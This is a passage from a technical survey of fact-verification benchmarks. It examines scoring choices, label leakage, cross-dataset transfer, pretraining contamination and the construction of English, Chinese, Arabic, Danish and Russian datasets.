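Equal weighting can give a few claims a large effect on the final score, as the counts in *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) show. AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, has only 57 unsupported claims, but they determine 1/22 of the final score, so each is worth 0.08 points. Hobbs and Hinson sell a checker that combines three models. It scored 79.51% on the full test set, ahead of the best average on the leaderboard as of 15 November 2026, 79.45% for Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max. If it had caught 32 of the 57 claims instead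 of 33, it would have been behind. Hobbs and Hinson give a 95% interval of 78.47% to 80.53% for their score and call the two systems statistically indistinguishable.

Scores have risen slowly. GPT-4 averaged 75.3% on the original ten datasets in 2024, and nimble-v4-max averages about 78.4% on the same ten. One of Hobbs and Hinson's three component models, a general-purpose frontier model, reached 79.6% alone on a sample from all eleven datasets. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, GPT-4 scored 59.2% and the top published systems still score about 60%. Faulty labels are a likely cause, since Seo and colleagues found many in benchmarks of this kind. The line between partial and full support is also a matter of judgement, and when partial support is merged with no support, a slightly lenient checker gets the most arguable cases wrong.

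Balanced accuracy also hides which error a checker makes. On the sample of 2,992 claims, two of the component models performed as follows.

| Model | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Reader C | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

Suppose a company runs each model on 1,000 generated sentences, of which 900 are supported. Reader A flags about 162 sentences, of which 68 (42%) are unsupported. Reader C flags about 262, of which 80 (30%) are unsupported. Reader C catches 12 more unsupported sentences but raises 88 more false alarms. Which is better depends on how serious a missed error is, and the one-point difference in balanced accuracy doesn't measure that.

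### CommunityFact

*CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) labels claims that circulated on X as "true" or "false". The claims come from posts with a Community Note, a correction written by volunteers and shown once enough raters find it helpful. A language model turned each post and its note into standalone claims, 15,992 in all, in English, Spanish, French, Japanese and Portuguese. About 62% are true. The task is forced choice from the start, because the dataset leaves out claims that the notes do not settle and the prompts require a true or false answer.

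False claims come from the post and contradict the note, while true claims come mostly from the note, so anything that distinguishes post authors from note authors could reveal the label. Singh and colleagues guarded against one such clue by telling the model to write true and false claims at the same level of detail. Other clues may remain, such as negation, which tends to go with "refuted" in FEVER but may go with "true" here because notes often deny things. One of the examples in the prompt is a true claim that a JPMorgan filing did not mention silver. A claim-only classifier trained on the 12,414 training claims would show how well the claims alone predict their labels.

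The scores are macro-F1 on 3,578 later claims. Without web access, the best system scored 71.6% and the weakest about 37% or 38%. Answering "true" every time would score 38.6%, and guessing in proportion to label frequency would score about 50%. With web search, Grok-4.3 scored 83.8%, and 85.8% when it also received the links cited in the notes. Some web results may include the notes themselves or reports based on them, which would be the same kind of leak that Glockner and colleagues found in MultiFC.

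These scores may be closer to the maximum achievable than they look. The researchers independently checked 361 examples and agreed with the labels on 90.3% of them, so a perfect fact-checker would score roughly 90% against these labels. Some disagreements were over contested legal or historical descriptions, such as the status of Kashmir, for which neither "true" nor "false" is a good answer. Singh and colleagues list the lack of middle labels as a limitation of the benchmark.

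### When the source of a claim gives away its label

Pooling datasets can cause serious problems when each source supplies different labels. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) combines 2,035 claims from SciFact and CliniFact into one benchmark. All the refuted claims come from SciFact and all the NEI claims come from CliniFact, so a system only has to choose between supported and refuted on SciFact, and between supported and NEI on CliniFact.

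The source-only rule from the section on NEI examples labels every CliniFact claim NEI and every SciFact claim supported, without using the text of the claim or the evidence. Its macro-F1 is 41.3%, higher than the 31.6% scored by the study's natural language inference (NLI) model, a DeBERTa classifier trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

The NLI model did badly because of how Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues tuned it. It gave each claim a support score and a refutation score that added up to 1, and answered NEI only if neither reached a threshold. They chose the threshold on 166 SciFact claims, all supported or refuted, and counted NEI answers as errors. Tuning with this scoring, penalised NEI, favours a system that never answers NEI. The best threshold was 0.52, so the model could answer NEI only when its support score fell between 0.48 and 0.52. On the full benchmark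 it correctly labelled 5% of the NEI claims. Its accuracy was 74.3% on SciFact and 27.0% on CliniFact, where it labelled 697 claims refuted although none were.

The study's main experiment has the same flaw. It combined the NLI model with a language model and labeled a claim NEI whenever the two disagreed. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points on SciFact but only 1 to 3 points on CliniFact. SciFact contributed no NEI claims, so every disagreement there became an error. The experiment can't show how the rule would work on a mixture where scientific claims of either kind might be NEI.

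Much of this was avoidable. The researchers removed 284 SciFact training claims because they had no gold evidence, but other users of SciFact treat those claims as NEI. Keeping them would have put NEI claims in both sources. CliniFact has no refuted claims to add, so the remaining remedy is to report each source separately and print the source-only score beside the pooled one.

Merging refuted with NEI would give both sources the same two labels, but a claim's source would still give some clue to its label, since 66% of the SciFact claims and 35% of the CliniFact claims are supported. The source-only rule would score 64.9%, compared with 57.8% for always answering "not supported".

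Merging labels would also change the ranking of the three language models in the study. The two-label figures below are approximate because they come from the paper's error counts and rounded recalls.

| Model | Macro-F1, three labels | Macro-F1, merged | Refuted claims found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 79.4% | about 81% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0% | about 84% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.9% | about 81% | 27% |

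Qwen3 leads by seven points with three labels but trails Llama by about three with two. It finds far more of the refuted claims but also labels a third of the supported ones NEI, and only that second difference matters once refuted and NEI are merged. Of the three models, Llama is the best choice for a tool that flags unsupported sentences, but it would miss most of the refuted claims in a tool that has to tell readers a claim is wrong.

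## Training on one dataset and testing on another

A fine-tuned verifier can learn patterns specific to its training data, such as the usual length of the evidence or the way annotators phrase false claims. It then does well on test claims from the same dataset but may do badly on claims from other datasets. To measure this, an evaluator tests the verifier on a dataset it wasn't trained on and compares its score with that of a verifier trained on that dataset (the in-domain score). The difference is called the transfer gap, and its size depends on the verifier and on how the evaluator sets up the comparison.

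### The design of a transfer test

In the full design, the evaluator trains one copy of the same model on each dataset and tests every copy on all of them, which gives a matrix of scores. The scores below are for five of the datasets that Pan and colleagues used with RoBERTa-large, all with sentence-level evidence and three labels. They are macro-F1, with in-domain scores in bold.

| Trained on | FEVER | VitaminC | Climate-FEVER | SciFact | PubHealth |
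|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | **89.3%** | 62.1% | 48.7% | 56.2% | 21.6% |
| VitaminC | 65.3% | **86.8%** | 44.4% | 50.6% | 22.0% |
| Climate-FEVER | 24.5% | 20.3% | **62.5%** | 39.4% | 8.5% |
| SciFact | 24.5% | 29.2% | 32.5% | **54.3%** | 4.5% |
| PubHealth | 34.4% | 30.7% | 24.2% | 42.0% | **72.1%** |

Scores are easier to compare within a column than within a row, because every verifier in a column is tested on the same claims, so the differences come from the training data. Across a row, the test set changes, and its label mix and difficulty change with it. For example, the FEVER-trained verifier scores higher on SciFact than on Climate-FEVER, but this could happen even if its training transferred equally well to both, if SciFact were easier.

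The evaluator should fix the label mapping before training and apply it to both the training and the test data. Mapping gets harder as the datasets get less alike. In FEVER, an NEI claim comes with sentences that don't settle it. In PubHealth, the nearest label is "unproven", and the evidence is a journalist's explanation of the verdict. A verifier trained on FEVER may handle NEI claims well but not have learned to recognise unproven ones.

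Training sizes in the matrix range from 868 claims for SciFact to 370,653 for VitaminC, so the VitaminC row may be stronger than the SciFact row only because its model was trained on more examples. The remedy is to train on the same number of claims from each dataset and also report the full-size results.

Evidence length needs the same control. Pan and colleagues built two versions of FEVER, one with sentences averaging 36 tokens and one with Wikipedia paragraphs averaging 369. RoBERTa scored 56.2% on SciFact's sentence-level evidence when trained on the sentences, but 28.1% when trained on the paragraphs. The claims were the same in both versions, so researchers who used only the paragraph version would have concluded that FEVER transfers badly to science.

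The evaluator should choose the training dataset before looking at the test scores. Picking the best one for each test set afterwards makes transfer look better than it would be in use, because someone who needs a verifier for a new subject has no labelled test claims to choose with.

### Eleven datasets and one model

The full study used 11 datasets made from eight sources. Three sources have artificial claims: FEVER, VitaminC and FoolMeTwice (misleading claims written by players of a game). Pan and colleagues count the claims in the other five as natural: Climate-FEVER, SciFact, PubHealth, COVID-Fact (drawn from a Reddit forum) and FAVIQ (search questions rewritten as claims). Eight of the 11 datasets have three labels.

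For each of those eight, Pan and colleagues compared the in-domain score with the best score from any other training set. The best transfer score was on average 20.8% lower in relative terms. In the printed matrix, the in-domain average is 68.4% and the best-transfer average is 52.1%, a gap of about 16 points.

This figure slightly understates the gap, because "any other training set" includes the other version of the same dataset. The best verifier for FEVER's sentences, for example, was the one trained on FEVER's paragraphs. Excluding these pairs, the gap is about 19 points.

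Verifiers also transfer better from artificial claims to natural ones than in the other direction. Those trained on natural claims lost 72% of the in-domain score on artificial claims and 56% on other natural ones, while those trained on artificial claims lost only 37% on natural ones. This was surprising because researchers had criticised crowd-written claims for being unlike real misinformation. FEVER's sentence version was the best training source for three of the five natural datasets with three labels.

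### Training size and the 800-example control

To test whether FEVER's advantage came from its size, Pan and colleagues cut every training set to 800 examples. The advantage disappeared, and the natural datasets transferred slightly better than FEVER. The team concluded that size contributes a lot to the advantage.

The conclusion may be right, but this experiment is weak support for it. The FEVER verifier, trained on 800 examples, scored 16.68% on FEVER itself, while giving every claim the same answer scores 16.67% on a balanced three-label test. On VitaminC it scored 22.2%, the same as answering "supported" every time. The Climate-FEVER verifier's score likewise matched answering NEI every time. No transfer score between the five sentence-level datasets exceeded 30.5%, while guessing by label frequency gets about 33%. The experiment therefore compares verifiers that had learned almost nothing,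 so it can't show which kind of claim transfers better once a verifier has learned something. An in-domain score close to the constant-answer score is a sign that the cap on training examples is too low.

Pan and colleagues also trained on a random subset of FEVER the same size as some training data they had generated by machine. The average score over five natural datasets fell from 43.3% with all of FEVER to 36.7% with the subset, so the additional data helped by about seven points.

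Training on generated data did better than either. A language model trained on FEVER wrote new claims about evidence from the target dataset, and a verifier trained on those claims averaged 54.1%. Most of the gain came from PubHealth, where the score rose from 21.6% to 69.8%. About 30% of the generated claims had the wrong label, so exposure to the target's evidence seems to have mattered more than clean labels. The method needs the target's evidence, though not labelled claims from it, so this is an easier test than transfer to an unseen dataset.

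Starting from a model already trained on scientific text was less useful. BioBERT, which was trained on biology papers, scored an average of 21% higher than BERT, in relative terms, on the natural datasets. But its best score on SciFact sentences was 50.7%, compared with 56.2% for the larger, general-purpose RoBERTa.

### The same test with two labels

Pan and colleagues repeated the experiment after removing NEI claims from both training and test data. The scores of the FEVER-trained verifier jumped.

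| Test set | Three labels | Two labels | Rise | Part due to easier guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 56.2% | 87.4% | 31.2 | 11.0 |
| Climate-FEVER | 48.7% | 80.2% | 31.5 | 12.8 |
| PubHealth | 21.6% | 58.3% | 36.6 | 19.6 |

The last column uses the chance correction from the section on two labels. Guessing labels by their frequency gives a macro-F1 of about 33.3% with three labels and 50% with two. On SciFact, the three-label score is 34% of the way from 33.3% to 100%. A two-label score 34% of the way from 50% to 100% would be 67.1%, so 11 of the 31 points can be gained without any improvement in the verifier.

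The other 20 points are a real improvement on the claims tested, but at most part of that improvement is better transfer. Separating refuted claims from NEI is also hard for an in-domain verifier. The one trained on SciFact had an F1 of 82.5% on NEI and 18.5% on refuted, so it too would probably gain from removing NEI. Transfer has improved only if the transferred verifier gains more than the in-domain one, and Pan and colleagues did not report in-domain scores for the two-label task.

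The two-label verifier trained on SciFact sentences scored between 27% and 44% on every other dataset, and on most of them it was within a few points of the score from always answering "supported". It had fewer than 600 training claims. If it scored no higher on SciFact itself, the FEVER-trained verifier beat it there by more than 40 points. The transfer gap would then be negative, but that would reflect the small SciFact training set more than anything about FEVER.

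Transfer failed most clearly on PubHealth. With three labels, the transferred verifiers averaged an F1 of 21.0% on supported claims, 4.5% on refuted claims and 7.8% on NEI. Answering NEI every time would give an F1 of 7.5% on that label, so the verifiers must have labelled most claims NEI, though only 4% are. Removing the NEI option prevents that error, but the resulting score of 58.3% is still only eight points above guessing.

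### The reference behind the gap

On SciFact, a verifier trained on other data scored 56.2%, and one trained on SciFact scored 54.3%. The test set has 321 claims, so a two-point difference is well within sampling error. Training without scientific claims worked as well because SciFact's 868 training claims are too few to produce a good verifier.

Pan and colleagues also trained the FEVER-trained verifier further on 150 SciFact examples, 50 for each label. It then scored 76.4%, compared with 33.4% for a verifier trained on the 150 examples alone. Only one three-label verifier in the study did better on the same test claims, scoring 77.4% after starting from a smaller part of FEVER, so 76.4% is a fairer picture of what a verifier can achieve on them. Compared with that score, plain transfer is 20 points behind rather than two points ahead. It is 15 points behind the 71.1% that Strong and colleagues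 list as the best supervised SciFact result they knew of, though that result is on a slightly different test set.

Training first on another dataset helped less elsewhere. Pan and colleagues write that it beat training on the 150 examples alone for all five natural datasets, but their table shows this for only four. On PubHealth, training on the 150 examples alone gave 43.6%, and training first on FEVER gave 40.9%.

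An in-domain score reflects the training set as much as the test set. A paper that reports a small gap between in-domain and cross-dataset scores should also show that its verifier performs reasonably well in-domain.

### Systems that build proofs

The matrix measures zero-shot transfer, as defined in the opening section. Strong and colleagues compared this with zero-shot generalization, using Zero-NatVer, the proof-building system from the section on rare labels, which was not trained for fact verification.

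Zero-NatVer runs on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and works in four steps. To check the claim that *Oliver Twist* was published before *The Pickwick Papers*, the model first splits the claim into short pieces. It then matches each piece with a part of the evidence, so that "was published before" goes with the two publication dates, 1837 and 1836. Next it decides how each piece relates to its match, for example whether they mean the same thing, one implies the other or they exclude each other. It tests each candidate relation by answering ten differently worded yes-or-no questions and averaging the answers. Finally, a fixed set of rules combines the relations into a verdict, here "refuted". Strong and colleagues value the method because the steps show why the system reached its verdict.

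Its two rivals, ProoFVer and QA-NatVer, also build proofs, but both trained on FEVER. The table gives accuracy.

| System | Model | Training | Climate-FEVER | SciFact | PubHealth | HoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProoFVer | BART | 145,449 FEVER claims | 43.4% | 49.2% | 61.2% | 57.9% |
| QA-NatVer | Flan-T5 | 64 FEVER claims | 47.4% | 56.7% | 61.8% | 63.5% |
| Zero-NatVer | Llama 3 8B | none | 51.1% | 58.3% | 70.0% | 60.3% |
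| Direct prompt | Llama 3 8B | none | 58.6% | 57.0% | 78.2% | 57.0% |

ProoFVer was trained on proofs generated by a program, and QA-NatVer on 64 proofs written by people. The Climate-FEVER and PubHealth tests omit the labels discussed in the section on rare labels.

SciFact has only 300 test claims here, so several of these differences are too small to interpret. Zero-NatVer leads the direct prompt by four claims and QA-NatVer by five. Even if those five were the only claims on which Zero-NatVer and QA-NatVer differed, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.0625, above the usual 0.05 threshold, and any further disagreements would raise it. ProoFVer's deficit of about 28 claims is probably real.

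The other test sets are larger. Even if the two systems made unrelated errors, Zero-NatVer's lead over QA-NatVer on PubHealth and QA-NatVer's lead on HoVer would both be statistically significant. Zero-NatVer's lead on Climate-FEVER would fall just short of significance. QA-NatVer may do better on HoVer because HoVer's claims, like FEVER's, come from Wikipedia.

Strong and colleagues argue from these results that using a stronger language model is more worthwhile than fine-tuning. Their experiment doesn't fully establish this, because ProoFVer and QA-NatVer were trained on FEVER but also run on older, weaker models. QA-NatVer's code could not fine-tune Llama 3, so there is no direct comparison of Llama 3 with and without FEVER training.

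The last row matters more for choosing a system. Llama 3 averages 62.7% over the four datasets when asked directly for a label, while Zero-NatVer, which uses the same model to build a proof, averages 59.9%. The loss of about three points may be acceptable in exchange for an explanation. Some of the direct prompt's lead may come from test data in Llama 3's pretraining, though Zero-NatVer may benefit from this too, if less directly.

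They also include a row that they credit to Pan and colleagues and describe as BERT trained on 800 FEVER examples, but none of its three scores fits that description. The Climate-FEVER and SciFact scores, 40.6% and 50.7%, come from BioBERT trained on VitaminC. The PubHealth score, 60.1%, comes from RoBERTa trained on COVID-Fact with two labels. Anyone relying on the row's description would be comparing two-label and three-label scores.

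### Cross-dataset results from 2026

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, ran nine systems on four English datasets: AVeriTeC, SciFact, Climate-FEVER and ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts about climate with 394,269 scientific abstracts. They did not test every combination of training and test dataset. They trained the fine-tuned models afresh on each dataset and gave them only the claims. The systems that had to transfer were two entries from the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, the winner AIC CTU and the runner-up SANCTUARY, which had to retrieve their evidence from each dataset's own documents.

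| System (macro-F1) | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 23.3% | 33.2% | 32.8% | 21.8% |
| Word-frequency classifier, claim only | 37.1% | 39.6% | 59.5% | 36.8% |
| Longformer, claim only | 37.8% | 43.8% | 60.7% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, claim only | 43.4% | 39.3% | 44.8% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B with search results | 43.2% | 44.9% | 32.0% | 34.7% |
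| SANCTUARY | 48.2% | 70.0% | 31.5% | 38.9% |
| AIC CTU | 37.1% | 48.2% | 28.7% | 33.6% |

SANCTUARY is far ahead on SciFact but scores below random labels on ClimateCheck, where a simple classifier that counts the words in the claim gets 59.5%. A system's rank on one dataset is a poor guide to its rank on another. The ranking also depends on the measure. AIC CTU won the competition because the official measure requires good evidence as well as the right label. On AVeriTeC, AIC CTU scores 53.6% by that measure and SANCTUARY 22.0%, but SANCTUARY gets more labels right, 70.9% against 60.6%.

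However, the size of the drop on ClimateCheck is doubtful. Usmanova and colleagues also report F1 for each label, and macro-F1 should be the average of these scores. It is for SANCTUARY on SciFact, but on ClimateCheck its three scores are 70.8%, 45.2% and 37.1%, which average 51.0%, not the reported 31.5%. The other systems that received evidence on ClimateCheck show the same mismatch. If the per-label figures are right, SANCTUARY still scores below the word-frequency classifier (61.6%), but its drop from SciFact is 19 points, half the reported size.

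They attribute most errors to poor search results. Giving Llama the gold evidence raised its accuracy by 14 to 22 points across the four datasets, which strongly supports this explanation on three of them. The explanation fits ClimateCheck less well. Search results cut the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy there from 53.9% to 34.5%, and gold evidence added 15 points, which would bring it to about 50%, still below its accuracy with no evidence. Part of the difficulty must be matching a scientific abstract to a post written in slang. Many labels can also be predicted from the wording of the claims, since the claim-only classifiers beat random labels by about 27 points.

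Faulty labels limit what any of these comparisons can show. Two Claude models reviewed 40 of the errors and judged that 38% were either the dataset's fault or debatable. Usmanova and colleagues treat gaps under five points as noise, which seems sensible.

The second study covers a related task, fake-news detection. A detector classifies an article or post as fake or real without any evidence, so it depends heavily on style and topic. Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection*, tested 12 detectors on 10 English datasets with all labels merged into two. The results are given as median F1 scores.

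| Detector | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on one other dataset | Trained on 200 examples from each dataset | Trained on the nine other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 86.5% | 53.5% | 85.0% | 60.0% |
| MERMAID, designed for transfer | – | – | 67.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 77.0% | 77.0% | 75.0% | 77.0% |

DeBERTa loses 33 points when it is trained on one dataset and tested on another, which leaves it close to guessing. In the third column, a single DeBERTa trained on 2,000 examples, 200 from each dataset, nearly matches ten separate models. As in Pan and colleagues' experiment with 150 examples, a small sample from the target dataset closes most of the gap.

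Qwen3's steady scores are less impressive than they look, because it wasn't trained on any of the datasets and the four columns essentially repeat the same experiment on slightly different selections of test examples. The table does show that a prompted model beats a detector whose training data doesn't match the test data. DeBERTa keeps its lead when the two match.

Some of the study's datasets count satire as real and others contain none, so part of each drop comes from a changed definition of "fake". Leaving the satire datasets out of training did not change the overall pattern. In the source table for the last column, BERT's ten scores match those of logistic regression to two decimals, which is almost certainly a copying mistake. The rows shown here have no such duplicates.

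A detector can score perfectly on one dataset and still do poorly on another. Fine-tuned BERT and DeBERTa both score 100% on ISOT, one of the ten datasets. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) reports a test of detectors trained on all of ISOT, using 1,267 political statements from the LIAR dataset. None reached 56.4%, the accuracy of calling every statement real.

### Test data seen in pretraining

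A prompted model avoids the transfer gap because it needs no training set, but no one knows exactly what its pretraining data contained. That data may have included the test claims with their labels, the fact-checkers' articles, or ordinary news about how the events turned out, and any of these can raise a zero-shot score. A small verifier fine-tuned on FEVER has been trained on far less text, so the two can't be compared on equal terms.

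The easiest check is to run the model without evidence. Usmanova and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 AVeriTeC claims, and it labelled 81.0% correctly from the claim alone, 38.1% with search results and 87.3% with gold evidence. Gold evidence added only four correct labels, which could be luck. The trained claim-only classifiers reached only 55% to 58% on this dataset, so the wording of the claims can't account for 81%, and most of that score must come from what Claude learned in training. The score doesn't show whether Claude memorised the dataset or learned about the world in 2020 more generally. Either way, an AVeriTeC score of 87% is poor evidence that a model can verify a claim about something that wasn't in its training data.

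In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what models know about each claim in more detail by asking six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, to write a fact-checking article from memory. Another model extracted the evidence from that article and from the human fact-checkers' article, and an algorithm paired the pieces and measured their similarity. If the similarity passed a threshold, He and colleagues flagged the claim as potentially contaminated for that model.

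They applied this to AVeriTeC and to 901 claims that fact-checkers published between October and December 2025, after the knowledge cut-offs of all the models that state one. They still flagged 17% to 29% of the new claims. Many new claims rest on old facts, so a model can judge them without having seen them before. Models scored up to 11.3 points higher in macro-F1 on flagged claims than on the rest, and the ranking of the models sometimes changed. On claims that were not flagged for any of the six models, every model scored below 56%.

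These numbers are rough. The automatic flags matched two annotators' judgments on 76% or 82% of 180 claims, depending on the similarity measure. An error rate of about 20% is as large as the share of claims flagged, so the true share could be quite different. Flagged claims may also be easier for reasons other than contamination, such as heavy news coverage. If we take the figures as they stand, with a quarter of the claims contaminated and a model's accuracy 11 points higher on them, contamination inflates its overall accuracy by about 2.8 points. That is enough to reorder closely matched models, but far too little to explain the 23-point difference between Qwen3 and a transferred DeBERTa.

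He et al. also define contamination broadly, so it includes a model rejecting a new claim because of chemistry it already knew. A fact-checker would call that competence, but it is a problem when the test is meant to measure how well the model reads evidence.

A second check, used in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026), is to replace the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders. Qwen3-14B judged 2,554 AVeriTeC claims without evidence, and hiding the names lowered its accuracy only from 71.0% to 67.8%. Recall on supported claims fell from 42.1% to 13.1%, while recall on refuted claims rose from 84.6% to 93.7%. Accuracy changed little because refuted claims are common, so the gain on them offset much of the loss on supported claims.

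Masking also removes a claim's meaning. The software mistook COVID-19 for a person's name, so the claim that Russia had developed a COVID-19 vaccine became a claim that some place had developed a vaccine to fight some person, which no fact-checker could support. The fall in recall therefore overstates memorisation. However, Lu and Setiawan report that recall rose for an older model whose training ended before the events, which suggests that memorisation does play a part.

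Articles published after a claim may report how things turned out, as Glockner and colleagues found in MultiFC. Lu and Setiawan also tested the effect of such evidence. Accuracy on AVeriTeC was 84.4% with later evidence included and 78.2% when they allowed only evidence dated on or before the claim. They attribute 3.1 points of the difference to hindsight and the rest to having less evidence. This split is approximate because they could find a reliable publication date for only 40% of the evidence. On QuanTemp++, a dataset of claims about numbers and dates, the difference was negligible because very little of the evidence was newer than the claims.

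Newer claims help as well, and some benchmarks now collect them continuously. *VERITAS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that adds claims every quarter. *LiveFact* (2026) includes a test in which models must choose a verdict before the event has happened, when no evidence can exist. A model that scores above chance on this test is relying on its prior expectations. The results of He and colleagues mean that a recent date reduces the risk but does not remove it.

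The most direct way to check whether a model relies on memory is to change the evidence so that the remembered answer is wrong. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) uses 10,866 claims from three fact-checking datasets. Some have evidence altered to contradict what a model is likely to remember, and others are about events after the training cut-off of every model tested. VitaminC's paired sentences allow a similar check, since a model that answers from memory will get one of each pair wrong.

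## What the English, Chinese, Arabic, Danish and Russian datasets contain

FEVER, CHEF, Unified-FC, DanFEVER and RU22Fact use similar labels, but they differ in where the claims come from, what the evidence is and who assigned the labels. The label mix below is the share of supported, refuted and NEI claims across all splits.

| Dataset | Claims | Claim type | Evidence | Label mix | What decided the label |
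|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (English) | 185,445 | Artificial | Wikipedia sentences, none for NEI | 50 / 23 / 26 | Annotators reading Wikipedia |
| DanFEVER (Danish) | 6,407 | Artificial | Encyclopedia passages, none for NEI | 49 / 34 / 18 | Annotators reading the passage behind the claim |
| CHEF (Chinese) | 10,000 | Natural | Up to five sentences that annotators chose from web pages | 35 / 50 / 14 | Annotators reading a fact-checking or news article |
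| Unified-FC (Arabic) | 422 | Natural | Web pages from a search, about seven per claim | 48 / 52 / 0 | The website the claim came from |
| RU22Fact (four languages) | 16,033 | Natural | Summaries by a language model with web access | 63 / 29 / 8 | The website for news headlines, a fact-checker's rating for the rest |
| RU22Fact, Russian and Ukrainian only | 5,829 | Natural | The same | about 76 / 24 / 0 | The same |

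The last column matters most for interpreting a score. A verifier has to compare a claim with its evidence, but only the FEVER and DanFEVER labels come from people who made that comparison.

### Labels that annotators decided

Nørregaard and Derczynski modelled DanFEVER on FEVER. Two pairs of annotators wrote claims from random passages, 80% of them from Danish Wikipedia and 20% from the encyclopedia *Den Store Danske*. DanFEVER is not a translation of FEVER, although *Do We Need Language-Specific Fact-Checking Models?* (Zhang, Guo and Vlachos, 2024) describes it as one. Its claims have no English counterparts, so an evaluator can't compare a system's answers claim by claim in the two languages.

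DanFEVER's NEI labels are also based on less text than FEVER's. FEVER's annotators chose NEI when nothing in Wikipedia could settle the claim, while DanFEVER's judged each claim against the passage it was written from. One NEI claim says that Lau Lauritzen directed both the silent film *Skruebrækkeren* and the Viking film *Når ræven flyver*. The article on Lauritzen may not settle this, but an article on the second film would probably name its director. An evaluator who searches Danish Wikipedia could therefore find text that settles a claim labelled NEI.

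The annotators agreed well on the claims that more than one of them labelled (Fleiss's kappa of 0.75 for one pair and 0.82 for the other), but a single annotator labelled the rest. The claims mention some subjects often, including Finland (184 times), Donald Trump (110) and Winston Churchill (73). Nørregaard and Derczynski do not say whether their ten-part split kept claims about one subject together. If it did not, the training data may have contained near-copies of some test claims.

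CHEF's annotators worked from articles on four fact-checking sites and one news site, China News. They extracted a claim from each article and labelled it according to the article's conclusion. To remove clues to the label, they deleted words such as "rumour" and turned rhetorical questions into statements, because Chinese fact-checkers often phrase false claims as questions.

The labelling guidelines in *CHEF* put every mixed verdict, from "mostly true" to "mostly false", under "not enough information" (NEI). A half-true claim gets this label even when the evidence shows exactly which half is true. A verifier trained on FEVER would not learn to answer this way. Results on CHEF's NEI claims therefore partly measure how well a system handles the mixed claims that other evaluators delete or label separately.

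The annotators read the fact-checker's verdict before choosing the evidence. They selected up to five sentences from the top ten Google results, excluding fact-checking sites, and if the pages disagreed they preferred those that matched the verdict. A second group then labelled 310 claims from the chosen sentences alone and matched the original label 88.7% of the time, so even a perfect reader of the evidence would score only about 89%.

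### CHEF's training mix and the clues in its claims

CHEF's training data has 2,877 supported, 4,399 refuted and 776 NEI claims, while its development and test sets each have 333 claims per label. (The training counts add up to 8,052, not the printed total of 8,002, so one of these numbers is probably wrong by 50.) NEI claims make up under 10% of the training data but a third of the test set, so a verifier that never predicts NEI can get at most 66.7% of the test claims right.

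The evidence affects the score a great deal. These are macro-F1 scores for a BERT classifier on the test set.

| Evidence given to the classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 52.5% |
| The text snippets on Google's results page | 60.6% |
| Sentences picked by a BERT-based search | 61.9% |
| The annotators' sentences | 77.6% |

Guessing would score about 33%. With only the claim, the classifier's gain over guessing is 43% of its gain with gold evidence, so it can still predict many of the labels from the cleaned-up wording.

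Zhang and colleagues looked for words and topics that give away a claim's label. In the training data, 92% of the occurrences of "Ministry of Foreign Affairs" and 84% of those of "movie" were in supported claims, while "virus", "vaccine", "Taiwan" and "Japan" were associated with refuted claims. Labels also varied by topic, with 72% of culture claims supported and 66% of health claims refuted. Negation, the best-known clue in FEVER, did not stand out.

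The researchers attribute the pattern to Chinese fact-checkers' reluctance to criticise politics and to strained international relations. The mixture of websites may be a simpler explanation for much of it. The researchers added 2,689 claims from China News, an official news agency that often reports on the foreign ministry, because fact-checkers mostly publish false claims. Another 3,413 claims come from two Taiwanese fact-checking sites, which would naturally mention Taiwan when debunking claims. Counting each word's labels separately for each website would show which explanation is right.

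To remove the benefit of such clues, Zhang and colleagues took 250 claim-evidence pairs, all supported or refuted, and had GPT-4 write an altered version of each. The altered pair kept the original label, but pairing the old claim with the new evidence, or the new claim with the old evidence, reversed it. In the resulting 1,000 pairs, every claim appears once as supported and once as refuted, so a system that reads only the claim scores 50%.

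| Verifier, trained on CHEF | Original 250 pairs | 750 new pairs | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 76.4% | 38.6% | 49.1% |
| mDeBERTa, multilingual | 82.5% | 53.3% | 60.6% |
| Chinese DeBERTa | 86.7% | 57.8% | 65.0% |

BERT's accuracy on the new pairs is below 50% because two-thirds of them reverse the original label. A claim-only system that was right on 76.4% of the original pairs and gave the same answers to the new claims would score about 41% on the new pairs. BERT did slightly worse, so it probably made little use of the evidence. Chinese DeBERTa did use the evidence, but its 65.0% accuracy is only 15 points above guessing. Two Chinese speakers agreed with 89% of the labels in a sample, so faulty pairs explain only part of the drop.

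### Labels that the publisher decided

Baly, Mohtarami and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating Stance Detection and Fact Checking in a Unified Corpus*, took Unified-FC's false claims from Verify, a site that debunks claims about the war in Syria. Verify publishes corrections, so the researchers rewrote each one as the original false claim. For example, a correction saying that FIFA has no plans to investigate a match between Syria and Australia, despite what pro-regime pages say, became the claim that FIFA does intend to investigate. Verify publishes no true claims, so they took those from Reuters headlines on the same topics. After removing rhetoric, claims about pictures and claims with several facts, they had 219 false claims and 203 true ones.

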